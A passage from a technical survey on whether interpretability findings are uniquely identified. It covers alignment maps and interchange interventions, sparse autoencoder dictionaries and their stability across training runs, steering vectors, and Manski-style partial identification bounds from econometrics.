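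The AND network satisfies all five assumptions, so we can use it to see how the proof works. Take a strange algorithm that first compares the inputs, setting V to 1 if p = q and to 0 otherwise, and then outputs V AND p. This computes AND correctly, because V and p are both 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network never compares p with q, and only adds weighted copies of them. We can nevertheless build an alignment map under which it passes every test for the comparing algorithm:

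1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Let the map send the activations for input n to the pair (n, n). Each coordinate alone now tells us which input the network received, so we can read V from the first one. V is 1 for inputs 1 and 4, and 0 for inputs 2 and 3.
2. When nobody intervenes, inverting the map gives back the original activations, and the network answers correctly as usual.
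3. Now patch the first coordinate from source (0, 0) into base (1, 0). The result is the pair (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we may choose which activations it stands for. In the algorithm, V is 1 because the source's inputs are equal, and p is 1 in the base, so the answer should be true. We therefore let (1, 3) stand for activations that make the network answer true, such as h1 = h2 = 1.
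4. Do the same for the other 11 mixed pairs, using different activations each time, and extend the map to all remaining activations so that it stays invertible.

IIA is now 100%, but we made the comparisons ourselves when we filled in the table. The network only needed to be able to output true or false.

The general proof replaces the numbers 1 to 4 with real numbers and carries out the construction layer by layer. The construction never runs out of unused activations, because there are only countably many mixed combinations, while uncountably many activations lead to any given answer. There are uncountably many because a small enough change to an activation does not change the answer.

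No rotation could pass these tests. In step 3, patching a single rotated coordinate can raise h1 + h2 to at most 1.35, and patching both gives the source's value of 0. Either way, the network outputs false where the comparing algorithm outputs true. In experiments on this network, then, only the copying algorithm passes if the maps must be rotations, but both algorithms pass if the maps are unrestricted.

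### Untrained networks pass the test

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on the hierarchical equality task: an identity map, which uses the neurons as they are; a linear map like the one in DAS; and a nonlinear map, which is an invertible neural network.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that compute equalities fell substantially in the third layer, much as in the original experiment. IIA was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. The conclusion that the network computes equalities early and that they are unavailable later therefore holds only for linear maps.

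The nonlinear maps even reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. But for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, every kind of map stayed around 50% on the trained network, although further tests suggested that the hidden layers contain this information. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. Gradient descent therefore does not always find the map whose existence the theorem guarantees.

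They also studied indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("A and B ... A gave to") or ABBA ("A and B ... B gave to"). It answers B in the first case and A in the second. Only the two largest models learn this task. But with nonlinear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The fully trained small models can't do the task, but the algorithm matched them too, though less well.

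The theorem does not cover these failing models, since it assumes that the network solves the task. A likely explanation is that IIA measures accuracy on patched runs. The map has to preserve the network's wrong answers without an intervention, but it can still steer patched runs to the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model. If a type of map scores 100% before the network has learned anything, a score of 100% afterwards is no evidence that the network has learned the algorithm.

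### Linearity as an identifying assumption

Allowing only linear maps is an identifying assumption, like the economist's assumption that rain does not affect demand directly. In the AND network, it rules out the comparing algorithm, which patching experiments alone would not rule out.

Assuming linearity can also produce a precise but false answer. If a layer encodes a variable along a curve, a researcher who assumes linearity may report that the layer has no trace of it. A high score for a linear map doesn't test the assumption, because it shows only that one linear map works.

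The assumption does not always leave a single answer either. The XOR network's hidden layer can be described as computing OR and AND, or as computing XOR and a count, and a linear map converts one description into the other. The assumption also rules out less in wide networks, where there are more directions to choose from. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with 16-dimensional inputs. It could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of a network is therefore a sensible check.

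Koopmans and Reiersol's standard requires prior knowledge to support the assumption of linearity. The main prior argument is that each part of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists successful linear analyses of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the studies assumed linearity and a search limited to linear maps can't discover that a nonlinear one was needed.

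The Pythia results are somewhat better evidence. A measurement of what a network has learned should be low before the network can do the task and rise as it learns. Linear maps showed this pattern. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linearity, but they cannot formalize the intuition. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so these maps may be learning part of the task too.

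Some small networks clearly represent variables nonlinearly. Recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so that the same line holds the symbol for several positions. For large pretrained language models, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation. Sutter and colleagues are less confident, and cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this as a linear feature with more than one dimension. Their reading is the relevant one for DAS, because a rotation that assigns two coordinates to the day can capture a circle.

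Overall, linearity is a reasonable working assumption for language models, but it has had few tests that it could have failed.

A compromise would be to allow nonlinear maps but limit their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe could memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the field never settled the matter. They see no principled way to choose the trade-off for alignment maps either, and call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

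### Does the map work on new inputs?

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on inputs outside its training set. The table we built for the AND network has entries only for pairs of the four known inputs, so it would be useless for a fifth. Sutter and colleagues describe this kind of construction as extreme overfitting.

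In a test on indirect object identification, a nonlinear map trained on sentences with one set of names had low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on sentences with another set. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, so the map did not reveal such an algorithm in the model.

Testing on new inputs can therefore reject some of the maps that the theorem allows. How many it rejects depends on how much the new inputs differ from those used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues also used held-out examples in their main experiments, but untrained models still scored perfectly because new combinations of familiar names were too easy a test. An experiment can't determine which inputs the algorithm is supposed to cover, so the researcher has to specify them in advance.

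Geiger, Harding and Icard centre their reply on generalisation. They compare the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive account of computation, it is trivial for a physical system to implement a program. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class C of permitted maps. A network implements an algorithm if some map in C re-describes the network so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it. If C contains every invertible map, the theorem applies, and a network that meets its assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

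Surprisingly, they are inclined to accept this. If explaining a system means knowing how to control it, even a bizarre map is a faultless explanation, because it specifies exactly which activations to set to get the effect the algorithm predicts. They deny only that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We almost always want to know what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and not just on a fixed list of inputs.

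Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in that both pairs match or both don't. If the explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad. They argue that an alignment map can support such predictions only if it uses representations native to how the system works, so that it maps new inputs correctly. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

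This reply shifts the identification problem from the claim "the network implements this algorithm" to the claim "this algorithm predicts what the network will do on these new inputs". If C is unrestricted, the first claim is nearly empty because it is equally true of rival algorithms. The second can be false, and experiments can compare rivals on it. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard have no definition of "native", and they expect the right class of maps to differ between systems and tasks. Experiments on the new inputs also cannot distinguish two algorithms that make the same predictions on all of them.

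Geiger, Harding and Icard also rely on bizarre maps being hard to find. They write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required interventions even with multi-layered invertible networks. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the same kind of map worked for the other two algorithms and for language models with random weights.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless?

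Some nonlinear maps are harmless. A concept may occupy several coordinates, and a method may recover that block of coordinates without determining how to arrange them within it. Statisticians call this *block identifiability*. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked whether this undetermined arrangement matters for causal abstraction.

They start from a constructive abstraction in which each concept depends on its own block, and allow interventions only on whole blocks. They prove that every such abstraction survives any invertible transformation within a block, even a nonlinear one, and any reordering of compatible coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Any other transformation breaks at least one such abstraction.

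Suppose two binary coordinates, x1 and x2, each represent one concept. Replacing them with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2 loses no information, because the change is invertible, but the first concept now depends on both coordinates. Setting that concept to 0, which used to mean setting x1 to 0, now means copying the current value of y2 into y1 rather than setting a coordinate to a fixed value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a circuit with this structure. One unit checks whether the first two inputs match, and another computes the final answer to the hierarchical equality task directly from all four inputs. We can recover whether the second pair matches by comparing the two units. But to change the variable for the first pair alone, we would have to rewrite the function that computes the final answer. They suggest that many people would not want to say this circuit runs the usual algorithm,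 although a broad enough class of maps allows that description.

Requiring a map to preserve blocks is different from requiring it to be linear. The first requirement allows nonlinear maps within a block but rules out linear maps that mix blocks, such as the 20-degree rotation in the AND network. Someone who has found the right blocks therefore doesn't need to assume that the coordinates inside each block are linear.

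Zaghw and colleagues illustrate this with autoencoders, networks that compress data into a short code and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference model and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well. They changed one concept in the reference model by editing that concept's block, and translated the edit into each of the four. The resulting outputs had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012 relative to the correct output, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction in those models.

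The experiment's conditions favoured the method, since the design of the autoencoders matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used labelled concepts to find the blocks. The theorem is also conditional, because it identifies which re-descriptions are safe only when the blocks and an exact abstraction are given. It doesn't establish whether that abstraction was the right one, which is the question Sutter and colleagues' theorem leaves open.

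### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva test only whether two networks share an interpretation, without trying to say what it is. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, an analysis of the small model might also apply to the large one.

Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit for the task, assuming that these changes leave the interpretation intact. It measures how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's, then checks whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score, which they call *congruity*, near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

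They first tried the method on a task with known answers, checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it also reflected the broader similarity among sorting solutions.

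Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva do not fully explain why.

They also prove bounds that relate the similarity of activations to the distance between interpretations. If the activations differ enough, the interpretations must also differ, provided that small changes to a circuit cause only small changes in the activations being compared. Similar activations show that the interpretations are close only if each interpretation leaves little freedom in how a network could implement it, because the bound is too loose to be useful when an interpretation fits very different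 networks.

The method doesn't require proposing an algorithm, but it still relies on the assumptions behind alignment maps. It needs a known circuit to determine which components can be altered, and searches for circuits often find several. It measures similarity with linear transformations, so two networks that encode the same variables would look unrelated if their encodings differed by a nonlinear transformation. The definition of a shared interpretation also depends on which maps we allow. Sun and Toneva point out that if we allow all maps, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any network implements any interpretation, so nearly all networks that solve a task would count as equivalent.

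## Are the features found in activations unique?

To test an algorithm with an alignment map, a researcher has to say in advance which variables to look for. Many researchers would rather have a list of everything a network represents, and they try to get one by breaking its activations down into features. They assume that an activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = Dz

Each column of the *dictionary* matrix D is the direction of one feature. The *code* z lists how strongly each feature is present on a given input. The researcher observes h for many inputs and has to work out D and z.

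### What sparsity contributes

Without further assumptions, the dictionary is not identified. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM⁻¹ and the codes Mz produce the same activations as D and z, because DM⁻¹Mz = Dz. Knowing the distribution of the codes may not identify the dictionary either. Suppose two features have independent standard Gaussian strengths. If we rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees and rotate the codes back by the same angle, the activations stay the same, and the new codes are still independent standard Gaussians because their joint distribution is rotationally symmetric.

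Now suppose that only one feature is present at a time, and that the two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every activation then lies on one of two lines, so the directions can be read from the data. A rotated dictionary can still reproduce the data, but its codes are less sparse. The activation (1, 0) has the code (1, 0) in the original dictionary and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated one. The absolute values add up to 1 in the original and 1.41 in the rotated one, so penalising this sum favours the original dictionary.

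The same penalty gives the wrong answer when the features always occur together. If both have strength 1 on every input, every activation is (1, 1). The original code has a penalty of 2, while the rotated dictionary has a direction along (1, 1) and needs only one entry of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. No other method could do better with these data, because when the two strengths are always equal, the activations depend only on the sum of the directions. For example, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) have the same sum as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

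A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network used to find a dictionary of this kind. Its encoder computes a code from an activation, and its decoder multiplies the code by D to reconstruct the activation. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with sparse codes. Some versions penalise the sum of the absolute values in the code (an L1 penalty), while *TopK* versions keep only the k largest numbers in each code. The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has coordinates.

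### Conditions for a unique dictionary

When a dictionary has more entries than an activation has coordinates, the activation can have more than one code even if we know the dictionary. For example, if we add a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), to the two above, the activation (1, 1) can be coded as (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1.41). Both codes are allowed if a code may contain two nonzero numbers, but only the second is allowed if it may contain just one.

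Suppose two codes z and z′ each have at most k nonzero numbers and give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero numbers. Codes are therefore unique if D never turns a nonzero vector of this kind into zero. The *restricted isometry property*, a stronger condition that also protects against noise, requires D to roughly preserve the length of every such vector. A simpler condition is low *coherence*, which means that no two columns of D point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions.

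To identify the dictionary as well as the codes, we also need data with enough different combinations of features at enough different strengths. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a strong uniqueness result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K features with no negative strengths, that the dictionary satisfies half of the restricted isometry property (it must not shrink vectors too much), and that every combination of K features occurs at a rich range of strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits, apart from reorderings of the same entries. A smaller dictionary could fit only by sometimes using at least twice as many features for one input.

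The variation condition is very hard to meet. With 64 of 16,384 features active at a time, there are about 10^180 combinations, many of which could not occur in any sensible text.

A second theorem by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice because it allows reconstruction errors and a dictionary too small to hold every feature. Such a dictionary still approximately recovers the most common features if the researcher allows the right number of active features per input and if, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

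Hierarchies violate that last condition, because a text about jazz is always about music. Let a1 be the direction for music and a2 the direction for jazz, with strengths z1 and z2. For any λ of zero or more,

z1a1 + z2a2 = (z1 + λz2)a1 + z2(a2 − λa1)

Both sides describe the same activation with two features, and each feature is active on the same inputs in both. So the direction for jazz is not identified, because we can subtract any amount of the music direction from it. Peng and colleagues prove that, for a simple kind of hierarchy, a large enough dictionary can still approximately recover when each feature is active.

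Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether separate training runs would agree. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data always give approximately the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the entries. Two runs with the same dictionary can still give different codes, because they prove that for some dictionaries we can replace any encoder with another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different entries.

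They also prove that two runs nearly agree on both if the dictionary roughly preserves lengths for the combinations of entries that occur in the data, the data are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is small on almost every input. The disagreement approaches zero as the error does.

None of these theorems guarantees that ordinary training finds the right dictionary. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that controls how often each dictionary entry is active. They prove that it recovers every feature when the data are sparse, non-negative mixtures drawn from their statistical model. They also report that it learns more consistent features than TopK in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, where nobody knows whether the statistical model holds.

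Nelson and colleagues ran experiments that suggest how large the gap between theory and practice can be. They compared pairs of runs on artificial data generated from a known dictionary and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity between matched entries, which is 1 for identical directions. Code agreement is the fraction of active entries that the two runs share.

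| Autoencoder | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: codes | Pythia: dictionary | Pythia: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also a penalty on overlapping entries and a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The most elaborate version agreed almost perfectly on artificial data but did slightly worse than plain TopK on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training it. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The reconstruction error was 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data, and Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of features.

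### Do different runs find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the entries of the two dictionaries one to one and counted matched entries as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their entries on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were four times as large. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

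Some of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run was active on short strings of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

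Such disagreement shows a lack of identification only if the different dictionaries fit about equally well. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective, and a run stuck in a poor optimum has an estimation problem.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this kind in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of runs (the *stable* ones), and about 10% in at most 5% (the *unstable* ones). They then pooled entries from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. The new dictionary had far fewer unstable entries than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much of the variation in GPT-2's activations.

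Removing some of the stable entries damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The experiment removed more unstable entries because they are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable entries.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable entries come from different choices of axes within a shared subspace. They generated 32-dimensional data from 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 features in a single plane. Twenty directions in a plane can't all be far apart, so these features have high coherence. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a learned entry for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The runs still largely agreed on the plane itself.

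In GPT-2, too, the subspace spanned by one run's unstable entries closely matched those from other runs. This is weaker evidence than the plane, because the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the activation space's dimension. Knowing that a feature lies in the subspace does not narrow down its direction much.

With more training, the unstable share fell until 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%. The choice of sparsity rule mattered more. With an L1 penalty, 81% of entries were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variation instead of 89%.

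### Does a larger dictionary settle the matter?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary finds a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of indivisible features. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

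Some of the transferred entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. Other transferred entries made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already in the smaller dictionary. These could replace the similar entries there.

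Larger dictionaries may also combine features that the network represents separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe a blue square as blue plus square, while one with nine can have a separate entry for each combination. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the first description has an L1 penalty of 2 and the second has a penalty of 1.41. Both reproduce the activation exactly, so using sparsity as an identifying assumption selects the nine-entry dictionary, which is the wrong one.

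To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries. It broke a direction for Albert Einstein down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct direction out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts may leave out something in many of them.

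*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the L1 penalty produces some of this behaviour whatever the network does. A dictionary optimal under this penalty never contains an entry that is active only when another one is. It therefore can't have one entry for base64 (a way of writing data as text) and another for digits in base64. Earlier work had found that a base64 entry in a small dictionary split into entries for digits, letters and encoded characters in a larger one. According to Dorrell, this split is not evidence that the network lacks a general concept of base64. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own entry.

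Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that does not use sparsity, the median share was 1%.

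They also found an entry for words beginning with "a" that partly split in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in the largest. The splitting disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active entries per input as the largest did. Merging blue and square doesn't reduce the loss of a TopK autoencoder with enough active entries, but it always reduces an L1 penalty. Some of the observed splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active entries.

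These findings are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who also found many matches between dictionary sizes. Common features seem to reappear fairly consistently across sizes, while the remaining entries depend on the size and sparsity setting. An entry that reappears is not necessarily a basic unit of the network's computation. For example, every large dictionary might have an entry for blue squares if they were common enough.

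### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its entries make sense. A language model writes a description of each entry from texts that activate it, and a score measures how well the description predicts where else the entry is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models.

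The test can give low scores, since they fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise at each occurrence. A random network without this noise still responds to the same word in similar ways, so an autoencoder can find entries for particular words. In the random networks, entries tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score does not show that an entry reflects anything the network has learned.

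Agreement between runs distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, even though the entries could still get high description scores.

### What causal representation learning adds

So far, the only evidence has been a large collection of activations. *Causal representation learning*, a field that tries to recover the variables behind complex data, usually relies on richer evidence, such as data collected before and after some of the variables change. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need evidence of this kind, citing proofs that unlabelled data cannot identify hidden variables without additional structure.

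*Sparse shift autoencoders* use pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts, without labels for which ones differ. Let c be the list of concept values for a text, and suppose its activation is Ac, where A is a matrix. If the other text in the pair has concept values c′, the activations differ by A(c′ − c), so whatever the texts have in common cancels out. For example, if one review is a rewritten version of another with a more positive tone, the difference reflects the change in tone and little else. The method therefore assumes that few concepts change within a pair, although many may be present in each text.

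If the changes are varied enough, the method identifies the concepts that change, up to their order and scale. It doesn't recover concepts that never change. If every pair that differs in tone also differs in topic, it can't separate tone from topic, just as an ordinary autoencoder can't separate two features that always occur together. The advantage is that researchers can choose the pairs, so they can often create the variation they need.

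*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) also explains why a weaker guarantee would not be enough to control a model. Suppose we recover the concepts only up to an unknown linear mixture. We might then learn one vector that makes a text more positive and more formal, and a second that makes it more positive and less formal. Half the sum of the two changes only how positive the text is. But to know this is the right combination, we would need pairs of texts that differ only in positivity and others that differ only in formality.

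### Is a steering direction unique?

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, for example to make the model more polite. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when one vector works, many others would have worked equally well. If so, a vector's success is not enough to identify it as the model's direction for politeness.

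Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each coordinate of the activation. Two vectors v and v′ have the same effect if J(v′ − v) = 0. Suppose there are two coordinates and one output, and J = (1, 2). The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 1) both raise the output by 3, as does any vector on the line through them. If there are d coordinates and J has rank r, the vectors equivalent to v fill a space of d − r dimensions. The length of v is also arbitrary, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the strength with which we apply v.

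The range of equivalent vectors depends on what we measure. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 coordinates. If we record only one number, such as the logit difference between a polite and a rude reply to a single prompt, J has one row and the equivalent vectors fill 767 dimensions. If we record the logits of all roughly 50,000 tokens, J could have a rank close to 768, and the equivalent vectors would then fill at most a few dimensions.

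The paper states that infinitely many vectors fit any finite set of observations of the model's behaviour. This is true if some direction has no effect on any of the prompts tested. GPT-2 has at least one such direction. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream doesn't affect the output, because every component that reads the stream first subtracts the average of its coordinates. But J differs from one prompt to the next, so two vectors that are equivalent on one prompt may behave differently on another. Testing more prompts and outputs shrinks the identified set.

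A wide choice of vectors is a problem for the claim that one of them *is* the model's representation of politeness, but it is harmless to someone who only wants polite replies on the kinds of prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that a working vector may also mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

### How much ambiguity each use can tolerate

We can train a linear classifier even if we know the codes z only up to an unknown invertible linear map M and a shift c, so that we have y = Mz + c instead of z. Any rule of the form "positive if w·z exceeds t" is equivalent to "positive if w·M⁻¹(y − c) exceeds t". A classifier trained on y can learn this rule without our knowing M.

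Nelson and colleagues' results on Pythia fit this argument. They compared four autoencoders by testing how well a classifier could detect known concepts from a few dictionary entries. Accuracy was between 90.6% and 90.9% for all four, although code agreement between runs ranged from 0.38 to 0.63.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering needs only the right subspace. This holds if we copy the whole subspace from a text that has the desired property, but not if the method has mixed different concepts, as with the two vectors that changed tone and formality together. Copying the whole subspace works because the choice of axes within it does not affect the copy.

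The choice of axes matters when we edit a single fact. Suppose one entry stores the capital of France and another the capital of Italy, and our dictionary rotates the two by 45 degrees. Raising one rotated entry by 1 then changes each original entry by 0.71, so an edit meant for France also affects Italy. A classifier could still read both facts from the rotated entries.

There is little direct evidence on whether more stable dictionaries lead to better edits. Nelson and colleagues ran two standard tests of the effect of removing selected entries, and the more stable autoencoders did not consistently score better on either. But Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both tests are too unreliable at their usual settings for evaluating autoencoders.

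## What can be concluded when the evidence leaves several answers open?

Searches for circuits, alignment maps and dictionaries often end with several answers that fit the evidence. Economists face this problem so often that they have developed methods for it, mostly since 1990. In *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, Kline and Tamer (2022) contrast two approaches. A researcher can look for data and assumptions that leave exactly one answer, or start from assumptions that seem plausible and work out which answers remain.

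### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose 60% of the students at a school sign up for tutoring. On a test scored from 0 to 1, these students average 0.7 and the others average 0.5. The estimand is the average effect of tutoring: the school's average score if every student had tutoring minus its average if none did.

If every student had tutoring, the 60% who signed up would still average 0.7. Nobody knows what the other 40% would average, but it must be some number a between 0 and 1. Likewise, the students who signed up would have averaged some number b between 0 and 1 without tutoring. So we have

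average if all have tutoring = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4a, which is between 0.42 and 0.82

average if none do = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6b, which is between 0.20 and 0.80

The effect is smallest when a = 0 and b = 1, and largest when a = 1 and b = 0. It therefore lies between 0.42 − 0.80 = −0.38 and 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62.

The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990. Their width is always 1 on this scale, because the weights on the two unknown averages add up to 1. Without any data the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range. But the narrower range always includes zero, so we can't tell from such records alone whether a treatment helps or harms.

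### Precision and credibility

*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper, 2008) describes two assumptions that narrow the range. *Monotone treatment response* means here that no student would score lower with tutoring than without it. Then a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.7, which raises the lower bound to 0. *Monotone treatment selection* means that the students who signed up would have averaged at least as much as the others, whether both groups had tutoring or neither did. Then a is at most 0.7 and b is at least 0.5, which lowers the upper bound to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

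| Assumption | Average effect of tutoring |
|---|---|
| None | −0.38 to 0.62 |
| Tutoring never lowers a score | 0 to 0.62 |
| Those who signed up would do at least as well either way | −0.38 to 0.2 |
| Both of the above | 0 to 0.2 |
| The two groups would do equally well either way | 0.2 |

Assigning places by random draw would justify the assumption in the last row. Without a random draw, subtracting 0.5 from 0.7 still relies on that assumption.

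Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls the trade-off in this table the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Stronger assumptions give more powerful conclusions that are harder to believe. If keen students sign up for tutoring, they would plausibly do better than the others with or without it. If teachers send struggling students, the reverse is more plausible, and reversing the assumption gives an effect between 0.2 and 0.62. The two ranges share only the value 0.2, and the records fit both equally well. A researcher who chose the wrong assumption would report a narrower range than before, but it would probably not contain the true effect.

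The data can sometimes refute a combination of assumptions. If both monotone assumptions hold, the tutored students can't have a lower average than the others. If the tutored students had averaged 0.4, at least one of the assumptions would have been wrong.

Manski recommends a "layered" analysis, which starts with weak, highly credible assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step. The table is layered in this way, so readers who doubt that tutoring is always harmless can still use the rows that don't assume this.

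### Response types and linear programming

In many medical trials, some patients don't take the drug they are assigned. These patients may differ from the rest, so comparing patients who took the drug with patients who didn't can mislead. *Bounds on Treatment Effects from Studies with Imperfect Compliance* (Balke and Pearl, 1997) showed how to calculate bounds on the drug's effect in such trials when every variable has two values.

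They sort patients by how they would behave in every situation. A patient may take the drug never, always, only if assigned to it, or only if not assigned to it. A patient may also improve never, always, only with the drug, or only without it. Together these make 16 types. Nobody can tell which type a given patient is, but the shares of the types must satisfy some conditions:

- No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1.
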